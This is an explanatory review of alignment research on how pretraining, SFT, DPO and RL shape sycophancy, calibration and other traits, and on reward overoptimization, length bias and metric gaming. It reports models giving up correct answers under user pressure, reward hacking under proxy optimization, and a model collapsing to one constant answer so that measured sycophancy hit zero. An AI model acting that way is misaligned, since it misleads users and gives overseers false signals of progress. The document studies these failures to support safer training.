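The gap may have persisted partly because the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than the risks in the test. Training aimed at the same behaviour might have closed more of the gap. Later training for helpfulness erodes some earlier values but not others. The timing of the documents mattered less. After post-training, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time when the team had added the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training,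 compared with 13.2% when the team had added them throughout.

The models trained on text about aligned AI scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven capability tests. Because pretraining is expensive, the team trained each version only once and couldn't measure how much of the difference was due to chance. In the behavior test, models also only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

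### Sycophancy at each stage

Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy, because people often prefer responses that agree with them. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation with three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model gives up a correct maths or medical answer when a user argues against it with increasingly elaborate rebuttals. The opinion test from Perez and colleagues measures how often a model sides with a view the user has just expressed. ELEPHANT scores personal advice on whether it validates the user excessively, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's assumptions.

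Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They chose 1,000 factual questions that every model in their study answered correctly, challenged each answer with short objections such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

For the version of OLMo 3 with seven billion parameters, the two teams found:

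| Test | Source | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short objections | Blank and colleagues | not reported | 12% | 32% | about the same |
| Elaborate rebuttals | Yang and colleagues | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Opinions | Yang and colleagues | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Personal advice | Yang and colleagues | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

DPO raised sycophancy on all four tests, by 20 points for short objections and 2 to 4 points for the others. Across all three model families, Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Every model's score after SFT was at least 92% of its score after preference training. They concluded that most sycophancy comes from pretraining and SFT.

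These percentages make the early stages look somewhat more important than they are. On the opinion test, a model that ignored the user's view would still agree about half the time. After SFT, OLMo 3 had reached 85% of its final score, but only 68% of its final excess over 50%. A high score after SFT also doesn't mean SFT raised it, since all three families scored lower on the rebuttal test after SFT than their base models did.

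SmolLM3's score on the rebuttal test fell from 65.9% in the base model to 24.5% after mid-training, a shorter stage with more selective data, and then rose to 53.4% after SFT. Comparing only the base and SFT checkpoints would show an overall fall and miss the rise during SFT.

### How neutral preference pairs raised agreement

Blank and colleagues traced the jump in OLMo 3 to the models that wrote its preference pairs. In nearly half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen response and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected response. This method, called delta learning, trains a student on the difference between a strong model and a weak one. In such data, the reward that best explains the choices is

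$$r(y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities that the strong and weak models give to response $y$. Anything the strong model does more often gets a higher reward, whether or not it makes the response better. Qwen3-32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, which corresponds to a reward of about ln 22.5 = 3.1 for giving in.

To test this, the team trained 15 students on pairs written by different models. The same logarithm, calculated from the two writers' sycophancy rates, accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy. With the original delta-learning pairs, the student gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the team swapped the chosen and rejected responses. SFT on the chosen responses alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, which suggests that the contrast within each pair matters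 more than the chosen response.

Larger models in the study were often both more capable and more sycophantic, so always preferring the larger model's response in training favoured both traits. The pairs looked harmless, as an AI judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of the chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones. Filtering out up to 60,000 suspect pairs didn't reduce sycophancy, because the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset.

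DPO doesn't always increase sycophancy. Tülu 3's official DPO stage slightly lowered it on the same test. For that stage, Tülu 3's developers collected responses from many models and used a GPT model to choose between them. When Blank and colleagues rewrote the preference pairs with the two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled the sycophancy rate.

### Same average, different weaknesses

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, each a path from pretraining to one released model. Their test describes an action, such as baking peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and asks whether it was morally wrong. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, so every checkpoint started from the same answer. A user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the checkpoint gave a second verdict.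 They define capitulation as

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{r}\left[\text{flip}(r, \text{opposing}) - \text{flip}(r, \text{neutral})\right]$$

Here $r$ is the first verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", and flip is the probability that the second verdict differs from it. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 changed its verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark and about 70% of the time after an opposing opinion, so its capitulation was 0.24. Capitulation rose to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of mid-training, when the developers introduced data containing instructions. In Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, capitulation stayed low until SFT raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Post-training raised capitulation in some lineages and lowered it in others, with a median change of 0.11.

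Which cases a model gave in on changed much more than its average rate of giving in. Huang and Cai tested how well an earlier checkpoint's responses to pressure on 240 moral accounts predicted those of the released model, after allowing for verdicts that changed without pressure. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the earlier responses didn't help. The base model's median score was 0.03. In six comparisons between models from shared bases, the released model's own DPO checkpoint scored 0.85 to 0.98, while another model from the same base scored 0.44 at most.

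For example, Hermes 3 and Meta's chat model share the same Llama 3.1 base. On the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised Hermes 3's chance of changing its verdict from 12% to 94%, but raised that of Meta's model only from 49% to 60%. Models that went from the base to RL without SFT kept more of the original pattern, with values of 0.33 to 0.94. So a trait can change during post-training even if its average stays stable, and finding where the model is now weak requires a new test.

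Measurements inside models also suggest that post-training strengthens something already present in the base model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared components of Llama 3.1 that help produce agreement. Ten of the strongest had an average effect of 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 after instruction tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted a sycophancy direction from a base model trained on only 210 billion tokens. Adding this direction to the activations of OLMo 3's DPO checkpoint raised an AI judge's sycophancy score by 16 points.

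### Why the sycophancy studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers asked different questions. Yang and colleagues asked how much sycophancy exists before preference training, Blank and colleagues asked how much DPO adds, and Huang and Cai also asked where sycophancy appears. Yang's and Blank's teams agree more about the direction of change than their conclusions suggest. Both found that DPO raised sycophancy in OLMo 3 and that Tülu 3 gave up correct answers slightly less often after DPO.

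The size of the effect probably depends on the questions. After SFT, OLMo 3 rarely changed its answers to easy questions in response to short objections, which left plenty of room for an increase. The rebuttals in SycEval included justifications and citations and already succeeded most of the time.

The two teams disagree more directly about the training data. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly examples activated a model's internal sycophancy direction. SFT and preference examples scored about the same in two of the three model families, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, which the team takes as evidence that SFT is the main source of sycophancy. But DPO trains on the difference between two responses, so the average score and the number of examples leave out much of its effect. In the team's results, chosen responses scored higher than rejected ones in all three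 families. The team also acknowledges that models with preference training wrote part of the SFT data, so sycophancy may have entered the data that way.

Neither account explains OLMo 3's largest increase on the opinion test, which came during RL. The arithmetic-hint experiment showed that RL can reinforce a model's tendency to follow users even when it rewards only correct answers. Yang and colleagues couldn't trace the cause of OLMo 3's increase because the developers had released the prompts and rewards for the RL stage but no responses to score.

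*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that OLMo 3's rate of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0% after SFT, rose during DPO, and fell to 3.9% after RL. Sycophancy on the opinion test rose at all three stages. Harmlessness therefore improved while sycophancy worsened during SFT and RL, but both got worse during DPO. Three changes in one model can't establish a general pattern, but they are evidence against a fixed relationship between the two traits.

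### Keeping the gains without the sycophancy

If DPO raises capability and sycophancy together, a developer needs to know whether it can have one without the other. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested this on OLMo 3 with the original preference pairs. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,E[\nu^2]$$

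Here $\nu$ measures how much the model's preference for the chosen response depends on its internal sycophancy direction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can still learn from each pair, but the penalty raises the loss if it uses that direction to do so.

With the best version of the penalty, the model kept almost all of DPO's gains on six capability benchmarks, while its sycophancy stayed near its post-SFT level. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Filtering the data and penalizing sycophantic responses one by one both reduced sycophancy, but each lost some of the capability gains, much as a lower learning rate would. These results are good evidence that capability and sycophancy rose together in OLMo 3 because of how the developers trained it, not because greater capability requires more sycophancy.

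The penalty requires developers to know which trait they want to prevent and to find a reliable direction for it, so it can't protect traits that nobody measures. Training against a direction can also make that direction less useful for monitoring. The chance that the original direction would rank a sycophantic response above a non-sycophantic one fell from 98% to 93%, although a newly fitted detector still separated the two kinds of response perfectly.

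### Pushing one value and measuring the others

Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, trained a model to change one value and measured how the others changed. They used ten broad values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including power, security and tradition. Before and after training, they scored each value from the model's judgments of actions in everyday scenes. The gain is how far the target value's average score moved in the intended direction.

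To measure how closely values move together, they calculated a rank correlation for each pair of values between the changes in their scores across scenes. They put these correlations in a table $R$ and combined them:

$$\text{nVAT} = \frac{\lVert R \rVert_F}{\sqrt{10}}$$

The numerator is the square root of the sum of all squared correlations. The published results are well below 1, so they must exclude each value's correlation with itself. A result of 0.12 then corresponds to a typical correlation of only 0.04 between the changes in two values. The measure also counts every correlation as a "tax", even if both values improve.

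The clearest evidence on optimization pressure comes from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which they trained with SFT and with DPO to give less weight to power.

| Training step | SFT gain | SFT nVAT | DPO gain | DPO nVAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −0.081 | 0.124 | −0.005 | 0.122 |
| 120 | 0.029 | 0.112 | 0.120 | 0.126 |
| 160 | 0.012 | 0.121 | 0.103 | 0.141 |
| 240 | −0.028 | 0.124 | 0.125 | 0.131 |
| 280 | −0.013 | 0.099 | 0.105 | 0.134 |
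| 348 | −0.008 | 0.128 | 0.109 | 0.158 |

DPO achieved nearly all of its gain on the target value by step 120. After that, the gain stayed about the same, while the values became somewhat more closely linked. SFT hardly changed the target value. Chen and Shen write that SFT achieved the higher gain, but DPO's gain is higher in their own figures.

The rise in DPO's nVAT is at most weak evidence. When the researchers steered four models with examples in the prompt instead of training them, nVAT stayed between 0.09 and 0.15, whether the target value's gain was 0.83 or −0.18. If changing the target caused the coupling between values, the coupling should have been stronger when the target changed more. Much of the measured coupling may therefore be background variation in the models' answers.

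### Calibration before and after post-training

Calibration is an older example of a trait that can worsen as performance improves. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) for the finding that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but instruction tuning and RL from human feedback hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. Suppose a base model is 70% confident in its answers and gets 70% of them right. If post-training raises its accuracy to 75% and its confidence to 95%, the model becomes more useful but badly overconfident.

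*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews two explanations for overconfidence after post-training. Reward models often give higher scores to confident responses whether or not they are correct, so RL reinforces confidence. Optimizing for human preferences can also concentrate probability on one answer at the expense of others that might be right. Developers may still be able to use the base model's better calibration. *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from the base model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version.

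*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that the effect of post-training on a reasoning model's calibration depends on the training method and on when confidence is measured. It compared SFT, RL and on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own responses and learns from a stronger model's probabilities for them. It measured confidence before and after the model reasoned through a problem. In models trained with RL, confidence before reasoning was a weak predictor of success, but confidence after reasoning was more useful than with the other two methods. In models trained with on-policy distillation, higher confidence after reasoning went with lower accuracy, so keeping only the most confident answers made the results worse. A developer who checks calibration at only one of these points could easily misjudge how training changed it.

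## Pushing a single reward to its extreme, with response length as the main case

Overoptimization experiments keep the reward fixed, optimize it harder and harder, and track a second score that isn't used in training. Unlike comparisons of checkpoints from different training stages, these experiments can isolate the effect of optimization pressure.

### A gold reward and its proxies

At OpenAI, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran what became the standard version of this experiment, described in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced human judges with a six-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of those labels, and optimized a language model against each proxy. They then used the gold model's scores as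 the measure of true quality.

The team applied pressure in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling, which keeps the response with the highest proxy score out of $n$ and gives a KL divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. The other method was RL, where the KL divergence grows as training continues. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

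$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial improvement and $\beta$ describes how quickly it wears off. Both depend on the method and the proxy. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak:

$$d^*_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The gold gain at the peak is $\alpha^2/4\beta$ for best-of-n and $\beta d^*$ for RL. For example, with invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-n peak is at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 responses.

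| Responses sampled | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

At 60,000 responses, a third of the gain is lost. Gao and colleagues found their formulas by trial and error, but they chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then successfully predicted the results up to 60,000.

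KL divergence was a poor way to compare RL with best-of-n. RL needed far more of it, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. The two methods looked more alike in plots of the gold score against the proxy score. Adding a KL penalty to RL had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, although this result may depend on the experiment's settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to regressional Goodhart and the eventual decline mostly to extremal Goodhart, which agrees with the theory of error tails. But the gold model is also a reward model. If it and the proxy both reward long answers, for example, the gold score will rise with the proxy score even when people would prefer shorter ones.

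### Larger reward models and more data

Larger proxies were more robust. In RL, $\alpha$ stayed nearly the same for proxies from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, while $\beta$ fell steadily as they grew. A small change in $\beta$ can move the peak a long way. For example, with $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 7 to about 20 and raises the gold gain there from 1.36 to 1.79. The size of the language model being optimized mattered less. A larger model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

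More training data also helped once the proxy had at least about 2,000 comparisons to learn from, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for this effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* and proposed a formula. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The gold gain at the peak of each best-of-n curve grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since $\sqrt{\ln M}$ is only about 40% larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600.

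Aouad and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the gain, for true scores that are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities limits the gain. If $p$ is 0.01 and $M$ is 300,000, the second quantity is 8.7, so allowing a KL divergence above 8.7 doesn't raise the limit further. Ten times as much data would raise the second quantity only to 11.0.

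The measured peaks fit the $\sqrt{\ln M}$ curve closely, but for the smallest proxies a $\ln M$ curve fit about as well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness. The experiments also used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates RL, without training the language model itself. Training could lead the model to produce responses unlike any in the sample.

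A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons only partly predicts how well it holds up under optimization. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this with ten reward models trained on data with different shares of flipped labels. Each model took a turn as the gold model while the others served as proxies. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the share of the possible gain it delivered was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for RL. Some proxies with similar accuracy gave quite different results. Kim, Kang and colleagues, in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, found that scores on existing reward-model benchmarks correlated only weakly with the performance of the optimized models.

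### Ensembles and rewards with several parts

If one reward model has errors that training can exploit, several together may be harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the average, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average:

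$$R = \bar{R} - \lambda \operatorname{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_5)$$

Suppose all five models give one response a score of 2, while another response gets four scores of 1 and one of 9. The second response has the higher average, 2.6 to 2. The first ranks higher by lowest score and also under the disagreement penalty, which at $\lambda = 0.5$ reduces the second response's score to about −2.5.

Coste and colleagues also mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement between human raters. With best-of-n, averaging then led to overoptimization, but the two more cautious methods did not, even at $n = 12{,}500$. In RL, these methods prevented overoptimization only with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final gold score.

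An ensemble protects only against errors that its members don't share. If the training comparisons favour long answers, five models trained on them will probably all learn to do the same, and then even the lowest of the five scores will rise with length.

Developers also combine reward models that measure different things. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two rewards. One measured how closely a reply's wording resembled that of a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. The team estimated true quality by averaging several other text metrics. When they optimized either reward alone, this average rose until the reward reached a certain value, which they call its proxy point, and then fell.

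The team then fitted a surface that predicted quality from both rewards together. Predicted quality peaked at different reward values from the two separate proxy points, so the safe limit for one reward depended on the level of the other. They also trained models to bring each reward to a chosen threshold and hold it there. Thresholds from the joint surface worked better than the separate proxy points, and raising or lowering the thresholds by 10% made the results worse.

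Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the shift in the proxy points to the correlation between the rewards. This is plausible, since raising one of two correlated rewards also raises the other and leaves less room to increase it safely. But they studied only one pair of rewards and didn't vary the correlation, so we can't tell how much of the shift it caused.

### Overoptimization in current training

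The particular numbers from the 2022 and 2023 experiments are now mostly of historical interest, because those experiments optimized models with at most six billion parameters. The rise and fall still occurs, however. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it in RL with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a response. In one run on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was below that peak by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

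A run can also get worse almost from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes an RL run on legal questions in which accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Of 320 test questions, 141 went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The model's responses became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller test, accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of the 476-step run. The correlation between the reward and correctness stayed close to zero during training, so the reward was probably a poor proxy to begin with. Stopping early would have limited the damage but might not have produced a better model.

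Overoptimization also affects DPO, even though DPO doesn't use a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that DPO and related methods get worse at high KL divergence. It adds that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the one before.

An example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows why the damage may appear late. In the example, a model can produce only a few outputs, and the proxy overrates two that are poor and initially rare. As optimization pressure increases, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40. The overrated outputs start with so little probability that they barely affect the average until optimization has made them common.

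### How training makes answers longer

Very long answers are also rare before training. Gao and colleagues use length to illustrate two kinds of Goodhart effect. Extremal Goodhart can occur if longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, because the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the range where this is true. Causal Goodhart can occur if informative answers simply tend to be longer, because rewarding length will then produce longer answers without making them more informative. The team had seen models in a similar set-up write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

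Singhal, Xu and colleagues (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023) measured how much of RL's apparent benefit came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). To separate the effect of length from other changes, they grouped responses into 20-token length ranges and compared rewards before and after RL within each range. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among responses of similar length, so other features accounted for about 2% of the gain.

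They then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

With the WebGPT target of $L = 156$ tokens, a 156-token response gets a reward of 1 and a 78-token response gets 0.5. AI judges compared the model's responses after RL with its responses before RL.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before RL | 100 | 203 | 59 |
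| Average tokens after RL with the learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The judges' own preference for long answers may explain part of this result, but not all of it. On WebGPT, the length-only reward produced responses that averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons. When the team instead kept the longest of eight responses from the original model, the responses averaged 141 tokens but won only 48%. RL for length must therefore have changed something besides length, and the team suggests it made the answers more descriptive.

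This extra benefit depended on the KL penalty. Without it, the length-only reward produced RLCD responses averaging 163 tokens instead of 98, and their win rate fell from 64% to 51%. The win rate fell from 56% to 53% on WebGPT and hardly changed on Stack. So on at least one dataset, moderate pressure toward length also improved the answers, but stronger pressure removed nearly all of that improvement.

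Singhal and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the reward models, whose scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. People's preferences in the training data favoured longer answers only slightly. Balancing the WebGPT data by length nearly eliminated the correlation but reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On that dataset, the model had apparently learned to judge quality largely by length. Augmenting the data worked better, reducing the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 on the three datasets without lowering accuracy.

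More recent reward models can have the opposite bias, towards concise responses. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how often five models preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one on school maths problems. An older model, DeBERTa, chose correctly 84% of the time when the correct solution was verbose but 50% of the time when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise (75% to 85%) than when it was verbose (56% to 71%). Removing the length signal from DeBERTa reduced its accuracy on verbose solutions from 84% to 47%, so its higher accuracy had depended on length. The same correction raised one newer model's accuracy on verbose solutions from 56% to 76%.

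Answers can also grow longer when the reward is accurate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, describes runs where median response length keeps rising after correctness has levelled off, typically between steps 100 and 200. It recommends tracking the number of tokens per correct answer. A model that averages 400 tokens per answer and gets 60 of 100 questions right uses about 670 tokens per correct answer, and doubling the length without improving accuracy doubles this figure. The guide attributes the growth to the way the training loss averages over tokens, which can favour longer responses even if the reward doesn't. It recommends changing the averaging and adding a hard limit on length.

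### Rewarding short answers

The obvious response to excessive length is to penalize it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, did this while training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO:

$$\tilde{R} = R - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

The experiment used $\lambda$ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four 600-step runs for each. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the models also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels, so RL alone wasn't responsible.

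Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their account, a reward model has several biases, so when developers penalize one, training exploits another. A simpler mechanism may also contribute. Phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" use tokens, so a length penalty discourages them even if the reward model doesn't score confident answers higher.

The length penalty was also very strong. At $\lambda = 4$, each extra token lowered the reward by 0.04, and the KL coefficient $\beta$ was 0.02. In the ideal solution, which multiplies a response's probability by $e^{\tilde{R}/\beta}$, one more token makes a response about seven times less likely unless the reward model scores it higher. GRPO normally rescales rewards, and 600 steps may not reach the ideal solution, so the actual pressure was probably weaker. Even so, the loss of accuracy may not carry over to a mild preference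 for short answers.

Singhal and colleagues had also tried a length penalty. On RLCD it cut responses from 94 to 72 tokens, but the shorter responses won only 44% of comparisons with those from ordinary RL. On the other two datasets, training with the penalty did not raise the reward at all. Much of these models' reward came from length, so the penalty removed the easiest way to increase it.

The effect on reasoning is less clear. A model that works through a problem in writing needs some tokens to reach the answer, but those added after correctness has levelled off are probably safe to remove. The concise version of OLMo 3 still improved during RL, so a model can become more capable while keeping its answers short. The unchanged MMLU score is only weak evidence about reasoning, because a multiple-choice answer needs just one letter. A better test would gradually tighten the length limit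 on problems that need different amounts of written work.

Ordinary reward-model tests wouldn't have revealed the rise in confidence. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere, even if the true reward of each response is known. Optimization produces responses outside that set, and the corrected reward may fail on them. They surveyed 30 published methods for correcting such biases and found none reported with the evidence needed to rule this out. They recommend optimizing against the corrected reward and then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the new responses.

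### Was brevity ever correlated with other good traits?

Brevity can stay correlated with other desirable traits under optimization only if it was correlated with them beforehand. Askell and colleagues made concision part of helpfulness, so the two are linked by definition. In the data that Singhal and colleagues used, however, longer responses scored higher, so brevity's correlation with the learned reward was −0.55 to −0.72. The four newer reward models gave higher scores to concise solutions in maths. The sign of the correlation therefore seems to depend on the task and the judge, and a reward model's score doesn't directly measure honesty or helpfulness.

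A single correlation also describes the relationship between brevity and quality poorly, because an answer can be too short or too long. Suppose the best answer to a question has about 150 tokens, and quality generally rises with length from 20 to 150 tokens and falls from 150 to 500. The correlation between length and quality could then be positive, negative or zero, depending on the lengths in the sample. Training that always rewards shorter answers, or always rewards longer ones, will eventually go past the best length. A reward with a target length avoids this, but the right target differs between questions.

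Brevity is therefore a weak example of good traits becoming less correlated under optimization, since it may never have been correlated with the others in general. There is better evidence that brevity conflicts with calibration. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, pressure toward brevity changed how confident the models sounded without making them more accurate.

### Zero sycophancy from a constant answer

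A model can also reach a perfect score on a trait by becoming useless. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, trained models on true-or-false questions in which the user states a view. They measured sycophancy as the share of questions on which the model's answer changed when the user's view was included. Their reward, based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, doesn't use the correct answers. The model writes 64 responses to each question, each with an answer and a prediction of the answers in the other responses.

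The reward has two parts. The information score pays for an answer that is more common than the group predicted:

$$I_k = \ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}$$

Here $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of responses that give answer $k$, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of the responses' predictions of that share. The prediction score rewards accurate predictions of the group's answers.

The team also ran an ablation, removing the prediction score to see what it contributed while keeping the information score. Nothing then kept the predictions accurate. Suppose that 75% of responses answer "true", but every response predicts that only 50% will. An answer of "true" then earns ln(0.75/0.5), or about 0.41, and "false" earns about −0.69, so training reinforces the majority answer whether or not it is right. If every response accurately predicted 75%, both answers would earn zero.

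In the ablation, the model eventually gave the same answer to every question. A constant answer never changes in response to the user, so measured sycophancy fell to exactly zero. Accuracy fell to about 0.50 because a constant answer is right about half the time on a balanced test. The table shows results for SmolLM3-3B before and after training. The training prompt asked for an answer and a prediction, while the ordinary prompt asked only for an answer.

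| Reward | Prompt | Sycophancy | Accuracy with the user's view | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Ordinary | 23% → 4% | 80% → 93% | 97% → 95% |
| Full method | Training | 26% → 7% | 73% → 93% | 92% → 92% |
| Information score only | Ordinary | 23% → 47% | 78% → 49% | 97% → 95% |
| Information score only | Training | 24% → 0% | 74% → 49% | 94% → 49% |

The ablation caused the collapse. The full method worked well on this model, reducing sycophancy and greatly improving accuracy when users stated a view. In the ablation, even the zero depended on the prompt. With the ordinary prompt, the model still answered questions correctly when users stated no view, but its accuracy was 49% when they did, so its answers changed more often than before training.

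Mytsyk and colleagues tried six versions of the reward, including one that rewarded only correct answers. In five of them, sycophancy fell and accuracy under user pressure rose. On the training prompt, the sixth had the lowest possible sycophancy but also by far the lowest accuracy. Someone who had seen only the other five would reasonably conclude that lower sycophancy goes with higher accuracy.

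The full method could still fail in the same way. When the team applied it to another model, Phi-3, the model later began to give identical answers with and without the user's view, and sycophancy again reached zero. Their automatic rule, which chose the checkpoint with the least sycophancy, would have selected this version. They instead chose an earlier checkpoint by hand, with 8% sycophancy and 84% accuracy under pressure, but they needed the correct answers to do so.

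## Training one trait and measuring the others

A single quality score can fall without showing which traits got worse. In their spillover experiments, each time Hunter and colleagues raised one of their 24 traits, such as cooperation, sycophancy, narcissism or care for the user, they scored the model on all the others, so their results show which ones changed.

The study used four methods to raise a trait: describing it in a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), showing the model eight example answers, training the model on 50 such answers with SFT, and using GRPO with a judge's score for the trait as the reward. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Some methods didn't apply to every model, which left 240 combinations of trait, method and model.

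### The spillover matrix

An AI judge scored each response from 0 to 100. The team converted a model's scores for trait $B$ into one number:

$$z_B = \frac{1}{\sigma_B}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p}\ln\frac{s_p+0.5}{100.5-s_p}$$

Here $s_p$ is the score on test question $p$, $n$ is the number of questions, and $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation of the converted scores across the original model and all the versions that the same method produced. The spillover from trait $A$ to trait $B$ is the change in this number when the researchers raise $A$:

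$$S(A \to B) = z_B(\text{after raising } A) - z_B(\text{before})$$

The logarithm gives more weight to changes near either end of the scale. Before division by $\sigma_B$, a rise from 50 to 54 counts as 0.16, while a rise from 95 to 99 counts as 1.34.

Untargeted traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the targeted trait (median ratio 0.27). They also tended to move further in runs that changed the target more (rank correlation 0.45). But the runs had different targets and used different methods, so this correlation can't show whether the relationship between any two traits holds as pressure on one of them increases.

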